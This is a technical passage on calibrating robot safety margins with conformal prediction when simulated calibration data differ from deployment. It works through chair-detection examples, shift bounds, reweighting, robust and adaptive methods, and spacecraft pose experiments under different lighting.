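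Rotation is the simplest case. A square chair 60 cm wide is 85 cm across when it stands at 45 degrees to the walls. If the detector centres a 60 cm box on the chair and aligns it with the walls, the chair's corners stick out by 12 cm. When Mei and colleagues rotated the simulated chairs, the threshold rose by 35 cm, about three times as much. The rest of the rise would have to come from other errors, such as a misplaced centre.

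Thin parts are hard to detect at a distance. With a 70-degree field of view and an image 640 pixels wide, a chair leg 2 cm across covers about nine pixels at 1 metre and fewer than two at 5 metres. If the detector misses a leg that extends 10 cm beyond the seat, the score is at least 10 cm. A simulation that uses solid blocks for chairs never produces this error. Neither does a three-dimensional scan that has lost the leg, because the leg is then missing both from what the robot sees and from the list of true obstacles.

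Occlusion (one object hiding another) has a larger effect. The score counts the full floor area of every chair visible from a position, even if only part of the chair can be seen. When a table hides half of a 60 cm chair, a box around the visible half is 30 cm too short. A good detector infers the hidden half from the shape of the rest, but less reliably for unfamiliar chair designs. Calibration rooms without tables leave out chairs partly hidden by a table, which is one of the most common ways a chair is seen in a home.

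Room size affects how far the chairs are from the camera. Opposite corners of the legged robot's simulated rooms are 11 metres apart, so many views show distant chairs with few measured points. In a small room the chairs are close and get cut off at the edge of the image, because the camera's view is only 1.4 metres wide at a distance of 1 metre. Room size also affects the spacing of positions. In a 16 by 16 metre hall, the same 2,000 positions would be twice as far apart, so a bad viewpoint can more easily fall between them.

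The geometry that must match also includes the robot's camera height and field of view. When Chen and colleagues lowered the simulated camera from 0.9 to 0.45 metres, the share of successful searches fell from 86% to 67%. Narrowing the field of view from 131 to 101 degrees reduced it to 73%. These figures measure search success, not coverage, but they show how much can depend on the camera setup. The real robot had the narrower view, so the team recalibrated in a simulator with a matching setup.

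### How many chairs, and where

Even with identical chairs and perfect rendering, the guarantee can fail because the rooms contain a different number of chairs. Suppose that each chair independently needs more than the threshold with a probability of 0.0537. A room fails if at least one of its $n$ chairs does, which has a probability of

$$1-(1-0.0537)^n$$

| Chairs in the room | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
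|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms that fail | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 24% | 28% | 32% | 36% |

If the calibration rooms have one to five chairs, all equally likely, the average failure rate is 15%. If the deployment rooms have four to eight, the average is 28%. To get back to 15% in the fuller rooms, the engineer would need a margin that only 2.7% of chairs exceed, half as many as before.

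Independence is a strong assumption because chairs in the same room are often the same model, so a detector that handles one badly will probably handle all of them badly. If they always failed together, extra chairs would add no failures. But crowded rooms also have more occlusion, which makes each chair harder to detect. The true effect could therefore be smaller or larger than in the example. The legged robot's map was rarely wrong in the real room, which held more chairs than the calibration rooms, but that test counted only the errors that showed up along the robot's route, while the score covers every sampled position.

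Even with the same chairs in the same numbers, two sets of rooms can have quite different scores if the chairs are arranged differently. People often push chairs under desks or line up several along a wall, but a program that places chairs at random rarely does either. A desk partly hides a chair pushed under it, and the nearer chairs in a row can hide the farther ones from most positions.

As in the legged robot's planner test, a failed detection leads to a collision only if the route crosses the part of the chair that the map leaves out. If 28% of rooms have a failed detection and the route crosses the missing part in a quarter of those, 7% of rooms have a collision. The share of failed detections that lead to a collision will be low in an open room with scattered chairs and high where chairs line a narrow passage, so a low collision rate in open rooms is little evidence about the rate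 in tight ones.

This is another reason to calibrate on detection errors rather than collisions. The resulting margin is stricter because it also covers errors that would not have caused a collision.

### Calibrating on other maps

Marques and Berenson (2026), in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, look for matching situations within environments instead of trying to make whole environments match. Their method, OCULAR, calibrates a simple model's predictions of where the robot will be one step later. These predictions are wrong on slippery ground, where the robot moves further than expected. Earlier methods calibrated such models with data from the same map on which the robot would later drive, while OCULAR uses data from other maps that look similar.

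The calibration unit is a single transition, which consists of the robot's state, its action, its camera view and the state that follows. OCULAR works in these steps:

1. Project the camera view onto the floor, so that it becomes a small map of the ground ahead, with labels for obstacles and types of surface.
2. Compress this map to a few numbers with a neural network and add the robot's velocity and action. Leave out its position on the map, which would mean nothing elsewhere.
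3. Use 70% of the calibration data to train the network and a decision tree, which sorts transitions into groups with similar prediction errors.
4. Use the remaining 30% to compute a separate threshold for each group.

During deployment, the robot assigns its current situation to a group and applies that group's threshold. The guarantee requires the calibration transitions to be exchangeable with those on the new map. Marques and Berenson also assume that the robot's dynamics are the same everywhere, so ice, for instance, is equally slippery on every map.

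They tested this on a simulated point robot with four flat maps, always calibrating without the map under test. On slippery ground, the robot's movements were 1.3 times as large as the model expected. The target was 90% coverage:

| Method | Calibration data | Coverage on normal ground | Coverage on slippery ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | none | 90% | 6% |
| One threshold for everything | tested map | 100% | 62–72% |
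| Thresholds by position, velocity and action | tested map | 91% | 93–94% |
| OCULAR | other maps | 91% | 91–94% |
| OCULAR without the camera view | other maps | 100% | 89–91% |

OCULAR did as well without data from the tested map as the position-based method did with it. The median size of its prediction regions was at most 15% above that of an ideal region. Without the camera view, the method could not distinguish ice from normal ground, and its regions on normal ground were nearly 60 times as large as the ideal ones. The single threshold failed on ice even though its data came from the tested map, because its 90% coverage is an average over both kinds of ground.

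In a second experiment, with simulated cameras at three snowy road junctions, OCULAR's coverage was between 90% and 92%. According to the paper's project page, the robot using OCULAR reached all its goals without a collision in all 30 trials on each of the three maps, but never did so with no calibration or a single threshold.

The 176,000 to 242,000 transitions in the calibration sets come from only three maps. If maps differed unpredictably, the method for grouped data would give no finite 90% threshold with only three groups. OCULAR can work with so few maps because the assumption of equal dynamics rules out such differences, and in these experiments that assumption is true by construction. The tests therefore show that OCULAR can use visual similarity when similar-looking ground behaves alike, but they give no evidence that such ground behaves alike on real roads, where black ice can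 look like wet asphalt.

Marques and Berenson also give the robot perfect obstacle detection and an exact position, and their guarantee covers one step at a time. They report that coverage falls below the target with some settings of the network and the tree, probably because a poorly chosen group mixes ice with normal ground, so it can have 90% coverage overall but much less on the ice.

### When the deployment population is unknown

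A manufacturer that has not yet sold any robots does not know how many chairs its future customers own. One could therefore object that representativeness has no meaning at this stage, because there is no deployment distribution to compare the calibration set with.

The usual reply is to state an intended operating domain and limit the guarantee to it. The manufacturer might specify dry indoor floors, rooms of up to 64 square metres and at most eight chairs. It can then calibrate for that domain and tell customers that the margin does not apply outside it.

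A limit such as "at most eight chairs" settles which rooms count but not how often each kind occurs. Most rooms could have two chairs, or most could have seven, and in the chair example the failure rates would be about 10% and 32% respectively. The manufacturer could survey prospective customers to estimate the frequencies, or avoid needing them by calibrating for the hardest permitted case. In the chair example, a margin chosen so that 15% of eight-chair rooms fail would fail in about 6% of rooms with one to five chairs. This margin satisfies the guarantee for any mixture of permitted rooms, but it is wider than most customers need.

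Using a separate margin for each kind of room is less wasteful. If each margin achieves 90% coverage for its kind of room, coverage is at least 90% for any mixture of these rooms, so the manufacturer does not need to know the proportions. Each kind still needs its own representative calibration set, and the robot or its installer must be able to tell which kind a room is. That works for room size and floor type but is harder for the number of chairs, because the robot would have to count them with the same detector whose errors the margin is supposed to cover.

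The domain's limits must also be checkable. An installer can measure a room or look for a mirrored wall, but can't check whether a room is "similar to our calibration rooms". A written domain also covers only the conditions its writers thought of. If nobody realised that the detector struggles with glass tables, the domain will not exclude them and the calibration set will contain them only by luck. A random sample of rooms from real homes will include glass tables about as often as customers own them, even if no engineer thought of them.

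## How a mismatch breaks the guarantee

When a threshold comes from unrepresentative rooms, the calibration data give no sign that the margin will cover fewer deployment rooms than intended. Chenni and colleagues measured such a loss of coverage on spacecraft images. The possible loss depends on how far apart the calibration and deployment scores are, and a short calculation gives an upper limit.

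### Where the rank argument fails

The rank argument needs exchangeability only for the claim that the new score is equally likely to take any of the $N+1$ positions. The other steps concern sorting and hold for any list of numbers.

Suppose engineers calibrate in simulated rooms where the scores are normally distributed (bell-shaped) with a mean of 0.40 m and a standard deviation of 0.20 m. The detector does slightly worse in real rooms, where the scores average 0.50 m with the same spread. These figures are invented, but the 10 cm shift is much smaller than the 35 cm rise in the legged robot's threshold when the simulated chairs were rotated. Among 19 simulated scores and one real score, the real one is the highest about 12% of the time, compared with 5% if real and simulated scores had the same distribution.

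With a tolerance of 15% and many simulated rooms, the threshold settles at about 0.61 m, because 85% of simulated rooms score no higher than that. In real rooms, 0.61 m is about half a standard deviation above the mean score, so it covers about 70% of them. The failure rate is then 30%, double the 15% tolerance, and the engineers would need a margin of 0.71 m to bring it back to 15%.

Matching the average score would not be enough. If the real scores also averaged 0.40 m but had a standard deviation of 0.30 m, the same margin would cover about 76% of real rooms.

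### A limit on the loss

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any one event. Call the distance between the simulated and real score distributions $d$. The limit on the loss follows in three steps:

1. Fix the calibration set, and with it the threshold $T$. "The score is at most $T$" is then an event, so its probability in real rooms is at most $d$ lower than in simulated rooms.
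2. Average over calibration sets. A further simulated room is exchangeable with the calibration rooms, so by the rank argument its score is at most $T$ with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.
3. Combine the two, which gives

$$\text{coverage in real rooms} \;\ge\; 1-\varepsilon-d$$

The first step assumes that the real room is independent of the calibration set. The coverage gap (promised coverage minus actual coverage) is therefore at most $d$.

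For two normal distributions with the same spread, $d$ depends only on the difference between their means. In the example, $d$ is 0.20, so the bound gives 65%, while actual coverage is 70%. The table applies the 0.61 m margin to other real averages, each with a standard deviation of 0.20 m.

| Average score in real rooms | Actual coverage | Distance $d$ | Coverage by the bound | Margin needed for 85% |
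|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 94% | 0.20 | 65% | 0.51 m |
| 0.40 m | 85% | 0 | 85% | 0.61 m |
| 0.45 m | 78% | 0.10 | 75% | 0.66 m |
| 0.50 m | 70% | 0.20 | 65% | 0.71 m |
| 0.60 m | 51% | 0.38 | 47% | 0.81 m |

The bound is lower than the actual coverage because $d$ is the largest difference between the two distributions over all events. For a shift from 0.40 to 0.50 m, the difference is largest for the event "the score is at most 0.45 m", so an engineer who used 0.45 m as the margin would lose 20 percentage points of coverage. The loss is smaller for larger margins.

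This makes the bound crude for strict targets. At a 99% target, the simulated threshold is 0.87 m and covers 96.6% of real rooms, while the bound guarantees only 79%. The failure rate is 3.4% instead of the intended 1%, more than three times as high. A bound on the ratio between how common each score is in deployment and in calibration is more informative here. If no score is more than twice as common in deployment as in calibration, the failure rate can at most double, however low it was.

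### Calibration rooms from several sources

So far, all the calibration rooms have come from one distribution. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give a bound that needs no assumption about how the rooms are distributed or how they depend on each other. The engineer gives each calibration room a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, fixed without looking at the scores, and the new room a weight of 1. Dividing by the total turns these into shares $\tilde w_i$. The threshold is the smallest value at which the shares of the scores at or below it add up to $1-\varepsilon$, with the new room's unknown score counted as infinite. The result is

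$$\text{coverage} \;\ge\; 1-\varepsilon-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde w_i\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(U,U^{i}\big)$$

Here $U$ is the list of all $N+1$ scores, $U^i$ is the same list with the new room and room $i$ swapped, and $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance. If the rooms are exchangeable, a swap leaves the distribution unchanged, so every distance is zero. The proof swaps the new room with a calibration room drawn at random according to the shares. The weighted rank argument applies to the swapped list, and the distances limit how much the swap can change the probability of failure.

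This generality can weaken the guarantee. For independent rooms, Barber and colleagues show that the distance between the swapped lists is at most $2d_i-d_i^2$, where $d_i$ is the distance between room $i$'s score distribution and the new room's. With equal weights, this bound gives a guarantee of only about 50% in the example with real scores averaging 0.50 m. Calculating the distance between the swapped lists exactly raises the guarantee to 57%, still below the 65% from the simpler argument, which uses the fact that all the simulated rooms are alike.

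The weights help when some rooms resemble the deployment rooms more than others do. Suppose an engineer records one room a day for 400 days while the depth camera slowly wears, and the score distribution moves by at most 0.001 in total variation per day. With equal weights, the bound allows coverage to fall by up to 40 percentage points. If each room has 0.95 times the weight of the next day's room, the bound allows a fall of up to 4 points. But the infinite score then has 5% of the total weight, as it would with only 19 equally weighted rooms, so the threshold is less stable.

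Barber and colleagues tested a geographic mismatch using US election data. They used 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the change in the Democratic vote between 2016 and 2020 in 1,957 counties elsewhere. Ordinary conformal prediction was meant to cover the true change in 90% of those other counties, but covered it in only 74.3%. Giving more weight to counties with similar demographics in 2016 raised coverage to 82.0%, and also using the weights to fit the prediction model raised it to 84.0%. The weights restored much of the lost coverage, but demographic similarity did not capture everything that made the other counties different.

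The bound is useful for simulation because it uses distances between scores. A bound based on images would guarantee nothing if the rendering had a flaw that made simulated images easy to tell from real ones, because the distance between the two would be close to 1.

In *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023) extend the bound from failure rates to average losses, such as the average share of a chair's floor area that lies outside its box. If calibration limits this average to 2% and the weighted sum of distances is 0.20, the average in deployment is at most 22%. They note that the true distances are usually unknown.

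### When the simulation is too hard

A mismatch can also make the robot safer than intended. In the first row of the table, real scores average 0.30 m, perhaps because the simulated rooms are more cluttered than real ones. The 0.61 m margin then covers 94% of real rooms, although 0.51 m would have been enough for 85%.

The extra 10 cm applies to every side of every box. A passage between two chairs becomes 20 cm narrower, and the enlarged box around a 60 cm chair takes up about 3.3 square metres instead of 2.6.

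The total variation distance is 0.20 in this case too, because it measures the size of a difference but not its direction. Barber and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, nobody can know in advance whether a mismatch will lower or raise coverage. Engineers who deliberately make a simulation harsh rely on their judgement that it is harsh in the ways that affect the detector. For example, a simulation with twice the clutter but a perfect depth camera could still be too easy.

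### More simulated rooms do not close the gap

A larger calibration set makes the threshold more precise, but what it estimates is the 85% point of the simulated scores. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), which applies the method to optimisation software, gives a bound that keeps the two kinds of error apart. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $N$ calibration cases, coverage is at least

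$$1-\varepsilon-d-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

At 99% confidence, the last term is about 8 percentage points with 400 rooms and 0.8 points with 40,000. In the example, $d$ stays at 20 points however many rooms the simulator produces.

Adding simulated rooms can even lower coverage of real rooms. Engineers who want 99% confidence choose a score above the 85% point in the list, and this margin also offsets some of the mismatch. The margin shrinks as the set grows. In the example, the 357th smallest of 400 simulated scores covers about 77% of real rooms on average. The corresponding score covers about 72% with 4,000 simulated rooms and about 71% with 40,000.

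### Reweighting

If engineers know how the mix of rooms differs between calibration and deployment, they can correct for it by weighting the calibration rooms, without collecting new ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the full guarantee holds if each calibration room's weight is its frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in calibration. The new room gets its weight the same way, and its unknown score again counts as infinite.

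In the earlier kitchen example, kitchens make up 10% of the calibration rooms but 60% of the robot's episodes. Each kitchen gets a weight of 6 and each other room a weight of 0.44, so one kitchen counts as much as 13.5 other rooms. Only this ratio matters. The weighting reduces precision, because 400 rooms now provide about as much information as 106 equally weighted ones.

The correction works only if a simulated kitchen is as hard for the detector as a real one. If the real depth camera misses chair legs that the simulated one picks up, matching the real share of kitchens doesn't correct that error. In principle, engineers could instead weight each simulated room by the ratio of its score's frequency in real rooms to its frequency in simulated ones. In the normal example, a simulated room with a score of 0.80 m would get a weight of about 2.4 and one with 0.10 m a weight of 0.42. But to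 calculate these ratios, they would need the distribution of real scores, and they could then read the right margin from it directly.

Weights also cannot make up for rooms that the calibration set lacks, such as rooms with a glass table if the simulator never produces one. Very rare rooms cause a different problem, which *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) illustrates with a constructed example. A tenth of the deployment cases come from a region of inputs that calibration seldom reaches. The total variation distance is at most 0.1 however small the region is, so an unweighted threshold loses at most 10 percentage points of coverage. But the correct weight for a case in that region grows without limit as the region shrinks. The scores there are low, so if one calibration case lands in the region, its weight can exceed all the others combined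 and pull the threshold down to its own score. Coverage is then barely above 10%. Capping the weights prevents this but corrects less of the mismatch.

When the ratio is uncertain, Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest computing the threshold for every plausible ratio and using the largest threshold. A manufacturer that expects kitchens to make up between 40% and 60% of episodes could easily do this. The margin grows with the range of ratios, and if the manufacturer can't rule out any ratio, the margin may be too wide to use.

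### Adding a margin for the shift

Robust conformal prediction requires less knowledge than reweighting. Engineers only need an upper limit $r$ on the distance between the calibration and deployment score distributions. They then choose a threshold that works for every distribution within $r$ of the calibration distribution. Whether the resulting margin is usable depends heavily on how they measure distance.

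With total variation, the remedy is to calibrate for a coverage of $1-\varepsilon+r$, so that $1-\varepsilon$ remains after the worst possible loss. In the normal example, that target is 105%, so the threshold is infinite. A distance of 0.20 allows a fifth of real rooms to have arbitrarily large errors, so no finite margin can guarantee 85%.

The ∞-Wasserstein distance suits this example better because it is in metres. It is the smallest length $r$ for which we can pair the simulated and real scores so that no pair differs by more than $r$. Here it is 0.10 m, because each real score is 10 cm higher than its simulated counterpart. Adding 0.10 m to the threshold of 0.61 m gives 0.71 m, exactly the margin required in real rooms.

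*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a combination of the two, which Aolaritei and co-workers developed in 2025. It allows most scores to move by up to a given length and a small share to move by any amount. With limits of 0.10 m and 5%, the engineer takes the 90% point of the simulated scores, 0.66 m, and adds 0.10 m to get a margin of 0.76 m, plus a small correction for the finite number of rooms. This combination seems the most realistic description of a simulator that is slightly wrong everywhere and badly wrong in a few rooms.

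All of these margins depend on $r$ being large enough. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) states that a threshold enlarged by $r$ covers every distribution within $r$ of the observed scores, but that if engineers picked $r$ by rule of thumb, no guarantee follows for the distribution the system will actually meet. They are assuming that the scores shift by at most $r$, which is weaker than assuming exchangeability but still needs evidence.

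### Generating scores for the current conditions

A robust margin is narrower if the calibration data already resemble the deployment conditions. Rahaman and colleagues apply this idea to a self-driving vehicle among other road users, whose behaviour changes with conditions such as traffic density or visibility. A neural network forecasts their movements, and the vehicle keeps a safety distance around each forecast position. To score an episode, the researchers divide each forecast error by a typical size for that kind of error, then take the largest result over all moments, forecast lengths and road users.

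Instead of calibrating once for average traffic, the vehicle calibrates for the traffic it observes:

1. Beforehand, engineers train a diffusion model (a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples) on data from several conditions. It learns how forecast errors depend on an observable number that describes the condition.
2. On the road, the vehicle measures this number.
3. The diffusion model generates several hundred calibration scores for that condition.
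4. The vehicle computes the threshold and adds a robust margin for the difference between generated and real scores.
5. A planner looks for a route that stays outside the enlarged regions and repeats this as the vehicle moves.

The diffusion model could also generate whole trajectories, but that takes much longer. In the tests, it generates only the errors, so the calibration data contains no simulated scenes.

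The tests used ORCA, a simulator in which moving agents avoid one another. The vehicle drove along a two-lane corridor with two other agents, one of them coming towards it in its own lane. Rahaman and colleagues created ten environments by making the agents slightly faster than in the original calibration data and moving their destinations sideways in steps of 0.03. The observed quantity was the agents' average sideways speed during a short initial period. They trained the diffusion model on five of the environments. Of the other five, the first lay outside the range of the training environments and the rest fell between them.

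The generated scores were closest to the true ones when the diffusion model received the correct sideways speed. Rahaman and colleagues then compared four ways of setting the safety distance, with a coverage target of 90%. The table shows results for a vehicle that plans its route once at the start.

| Calibration scores | Robust margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From one fixed condition | None | Frequent safety violations |
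| Generated for the observed condition | None | Some safety violations |
| Generated for the observed condition | Estimated from test data | Near-perfect safety, coverage target met |
| Generated for the observed condition | Calculated from the generator's error | Near-perfect safety, coverage target met |

Replanning at every step made collisions rarer even where coverage was too low, because the vehicle could react to what the other agents actually did. The second row is the most relevant to simulated calibration, because data generated for the right condition still needed a margin for the generator's errors.

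The two robust versions differ in how they set the shift radius $r$. The first estimates the ∞-Wasserstein distance between generated scores and scores from a few "real" episodes (here, from ORCA) in the same condition. A few episodes may not include the rare large errors that determine this distance. For a condition without data, Rahaman and colleagues suggest pooling episodes from the most similar conditions. They also mention letting engineers adjust $r$ by trial and error, but then the guarantee no longer holds.

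The second version calculates $r$ from the diffusion model's error on held-out data and from estimates of how smoothly its output varies. This $r$ limits the 2-Wasserstein distance, a root-mean-square difference between paired scores, but the vehicle uses it as a limit on the largest difference. The guarantee does not follow, because a few differences can be large even when the average is small. A valid margin would have to be wider. For example, at most one sixteenth of the scores can differ by more than $4r$, so for 90% coverage the vehicle could use roughly the 96% point of the generated scores plus $4r$. The good test results for this version are evidence that the margin was wide enough in these ten environments, but they do not prove the guarantee.

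Planning alone took 42 milliseconds per step, and planning plus generating 500 to 1,000 scores took less than half a second. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use. But the simulation advances in steps of an eighth of a second, so a vehicle that needed the full half second would be four steps behind when its plan was ready.

ORCA supplied both the training data and the test episodes, so the experiment shows that the method can handle a change of conditions within one simulator. It does not test the step from simulation to real traffic. The method also needs training data from a range of conditions and a number that identifies the current condition. For an indoor robot, that number might be room size or brightness, but neither would reveal a hidden defect in the depth camera. Engineers who have some real trials can use them to correct the simulated scores directly.

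### Adjusting the margin during use

Adaptive conformal prediction takes a different approach and changes the threshold according to the robot's recent failures. Gibbs and Candès introduced it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). At each step $t$, the system uses the $1-\alpha_t$ point of its past scores as the threshold and then updates

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\varepsilon-\text{err}_t)$$

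where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the threshold was too small and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a failure lowers $\alpha$ by 0.009 and so widens the margin, while a success raises it by 0.001. Nine successes cancel one failure, which pushes the failure rate towards 10%. Gibbs and Candès prove that the long-run rate is correct whatever process generates the data, so the method needs no knowledge of the shift at all.

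A system with a correct long-run average can still fail many times in a row. One that starts at $\alpha = 0.1$ with these settings can fail 12 times in a row before $\alpha$ drops below zero and the margin becomes infinite. The run of failures can be longer if many easy cases have raised $\alpha$ first. A correct average over the year does not protect a pedestrian who steps in front of the vehicle during such a run, which is why Rahaman and colleagues chose a robust margin instead.

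A small step size $\gamma$ makes the margin slow to follow a change, while a large one can make it oscillate, according to *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025). In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès proved bounds on the error over shorter periods for a version that adapts to the size of the shift without knowing it beforehand. These bounds require the scores to have a reasonably smooth distribution, and they still apply only to averages over a period.

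The robot must also find out after each prediction whether its margin was large enough. This is easy for forecasts of movement, because a vehicle can see a second later where a pedestrian went. But a robot that has crossed a living room without a collision doesn't learn whether a chair leg away from its route stuck out of the chair's box, so it has no reliable result to use in the update.

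## Lighting and camera appearance: what the measurements show

Researchers can change the light in a scene without moving any objects, so lighting is one of the few mismatches whose effect on coverage they can measure separately. The most detailed measurements come from images of a spacecraft, and applying them to a robot in a living room takes some care.

### How light reaches the score

A colour camera records brightness, so its images change with the light. In a dim room the camera either exposes for longer, which blurs movement, or amplifies a weak signal, which adds noise. Direct sun can saturate pixels, so they reach their maximum value and lose all detail. A network may mistake the edge of a hard shadow for the edge of an object, and a polished floor shows an upside-down reflection of a chair. Any of these effects can shift a predicted box or hide a chair leg, which raises the room's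 score even though no furniture has moved.

Depth sensors depend on light in different ways:

| Sensor | How it measures depth | Dim light | Direct sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereo camera | Matches details between two images | Poor | Works, apart from glare |
| Structured light | Projects a pattern and records its distortion | Works | Often fails |
| Time-of-flight camera | Times the return of its own infrared light | Works | Noisy |
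| Scanning lidar | Times laser pulses, one direction after another | Works | Works |

Stereo works poorly on surfaces without texture, and lidar is accurate in sunlight but gives sparse, irregular measurements (*Recent Trends in 3D Reconstruction of General Non-Rigid Scenes*, 2024). The sun's infrared light interferes with both structured light and time-of-flight cameras. *Design and Construction of Unmanned Ground Vehicles for Sub-Canopy Plant Phenotyping* (2019), which describes a farm robot, explains this problem for time-of-flight cameras. Structured light also works poorly on reflective surfaces (*Large Language Models and 3D Vision for Intelligent Robotic Perception and Autonomy*, 2025).

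*Kinect Range Sensing* (2015) compares how two generations of Microsoft's Kinect sensor perform under background light. The older, structured-light version lost every pixel once the light exceeded about 1 microwatt per square centimetre. The newer time-of-flight version still measured every pixel at 20 times that level, but its noise rose from at most 11 mm to as much as 42 mm. The hardware is old, but the difference shows why a calibration set for one depth sensor may be useless for another in the same sunny room.

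Dixit and colleagues' legged robot carried a ZED 2i stereo camera, which measures depth by matching two ordinary images. The robot's chair detector receives no colour, but lighting and wall colour can still affect it through errors in the depth measurements. For example, a dark corner or a blank white wall can give the detector wrong depths.

### Sensor errors as part of the environment

Dixit and colleagues propose an extension that counts such errors as part of the environment. The proof still holds because it treats each environment as one draw, whatever the environment contains.

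The simulator then has to sample a whole room's errors together, because getting the typical error right at each position is not enough. Suppose the detector is perfect apart from sensor noise, and the noise at each position requires an enlargement that is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 cm. If the noise is independent at each of 2,000 positions, almost every room has a few very bad positions, and the threshold for 85% coverage is 7.5 cm. If the noise is the same everywhere in a room, because it comes from that room's light, the threshold is 2.1 cm, even though single measurements would look the same in both cases.

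That mistake makes the margin too wide, but giving every room the same average noise makes it too narrow. Suppose the noise is independent between positions, with a standard deviation of 1 cm in four rooms out of five and 5 cm in the fifth, where the sun comes in. A simulator that gives every room the average of 1.8 cm produces a threshold of 6.8 cm, when the correct threshold is 16 cm. The lower threshold is more than enough for the shaded rooms but too small for nearly all the sunny ones, so coverage is 80% instead of 85%.

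A simulator therefore needs realistic lighting in each room, a realistic proportion of bright and dark rooms, and a sensor model that reproduces the errors that lighting causes. A scene reconstructed from photographs has one fixed kind of lighting. Light that stays constant during an episode but differs between morning and evening fits the definition, as long as the calibration set samples the hours when the robot will work.

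### Spacecraft images under two kinds of light

Chenni and colleagues measured the effect of incorrect lighting in calibration images. Their system estimates the pose (position and orientation) of a satellite called Tango from a single camera image. Developers have no labelled photographs from orbit, so they train and calibrate on computer-generated images.

The dataset, SPEED+, has 59,960 synthetic images and two sets of real photographs of a Tango mock-up in a laboratory. The first real set, Lightbox, has 6,740 photographs under diffuse light that imitates sunlight reflected from the Earth. The second, Sunlamp, has 2,791 under a direct lamp that imitates the sun and causes strong reflections and lens flare. Dolgov points out in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) that distances and poses follow the same distributions in the synthetic and real sets, so only the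 appearance differs. The synthetic and real images differ in materials and camera noise as well as light, but both real sets show the same mock-up, so comparing those two sets tests the effect of light more cleanly.

The network predicts where 11 known points on the satellite appear in the image and gives a confidence for each. An image's score is the largest product of pixel error and confidence among the 11 points, so it is highest when a prediction has both a large error and high confidence. In use, the system draws a disk around each predicted location, with a radius equal to the threshold divided by that point's confidence. It then outputs all poses that would put every point inside its disk.

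If no pose fits all the disks, the answer set is empty, and an operator can see that and discard the estimate. The dangerous case is a silent failure, in which the set contains plausible poses but not the true one. The table gives the results with calibration on synthetic images.

| Promised coverage | Lightbox: covered | Lightbox: empty set | Lightbox: silent failure | Sunlamp: covered | Sunlamp: empty set | Sunlamp: silent failure |
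|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80.4% | 11.6% | 8.0% | 66.0% | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| 80% | 31.2% | 27.5% | 41.3% | 10.6% | 48.5% | 40.9% |
| 70% | 10.4% | 46.1% | 43.5% | 1.5% | 72.4% | 26.0% |

At the 90% level, almost one in five Sunlamp images failed silently, getting a wrong answer that looked valid. Lower levels give smaller disks, which miss the true points more often but are also more often inconsistent with each other. Sunlamp therefore has fewer silent failures at 70% than at 80%, despite worse coverage.

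A margin around a chair can't produce anything like an empty set. The enlarged box is always a possible place for a chair, so the robot never gets a warning when the margin is too small.

### Translating the calibration images

Labelled real photographs would solve the problem, but a mission does not have them before launch. Chenni and colleagues instead change the look of the synthetic calibration images:

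1. Train an image-translation network on synthetic images and on real photographs without pose labels. Each of the two kinds of light gets its own translator.
2. Translate every synthetic calibration image into the real style. Reflections, glare and sensor noise appear, while the satellite keeps its outline and position.
3. Keep the original label, which is still correct because the pose depends on geometry and not on appearance.
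4. Run the unchanged pose network on the translated images, compute the scores and take the threshold in the usual way.

The choice of image translator hardly affected coverage, which differed by at most half a percentage point between CycleGAN and DUNIT. CycleGAN learns to convert whole images and to convert them back, while DUNIT handles the satellite separately from the background.

With a coverage target of 90%, calibration on CycleGAN's images covered 93.6% of Lightbox and 92.9% of Sunlamp, and silent failures fell to 2.9% on both. With a 95% target, coverage was slightly too low, at 94.5% and 93.7%. With a 70% target, it was still 92.1% and 87.9%, far above the target. The translated images are evidently harder for the network than most of the real ones, perhaps because CycleGAN overexposes parts of the satellite.

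The extra coverage makes the predictions less precise. In the example images that Chenni and colleagues show for the 90% level, the median disk radius is between 86 and 111 pixels, compared with about 11 pixels for synthetic calibration. They also compute a single best estimate by averaging poses sampled from the disks. With the larger disks, the median position error of that estimate rises from 3 cm on Lightbox and 4 cm on Sunlamp to about 12 cm. A robot could face the same tradeoff if a small safety margin fails too often and a larger one blocks its path.

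Coverage is not formally guaranteed. The bound from the previous section applies, but calculating it requires the distance between translated and real scores, which nobody can measure without labelled real images. The experiment also favoured the translators, because they trained on unlabelled photographs from the same two sets that supplied the test images, and Chenni and colleagues used all the real photographs for testing. Coverage could drop again in a mission with a kind of light missing from those photographs.

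This requirement would be easier to meet on the ground. A robot can record hours of unlabelled video in a customer's building, whereas a satellite operator may have no images from orbit. But chairs are harder to translate than a satellite. If the translator erases a thin chair leg from an image, the label still includes the leg, and the margin grows to cover an error that the detector did not make. If the detector uses depth, engineers would have to reproduce the depth sensor's errors instead of translating colours.

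### Why the 95% level held

With untranslated synthetic images and a promised coverage of 95%, Chenni and colleagues found actual coverage of 96.6% on Lightbox and 96.8% on Sunlamp. On Sunlamp, however, coverage fell to 66.0% when the promised level was 90% and to 1.5% when it was 70%. An engineer who tested only the 95% level would have missed this drop and concluded that the synthetic images were representative.

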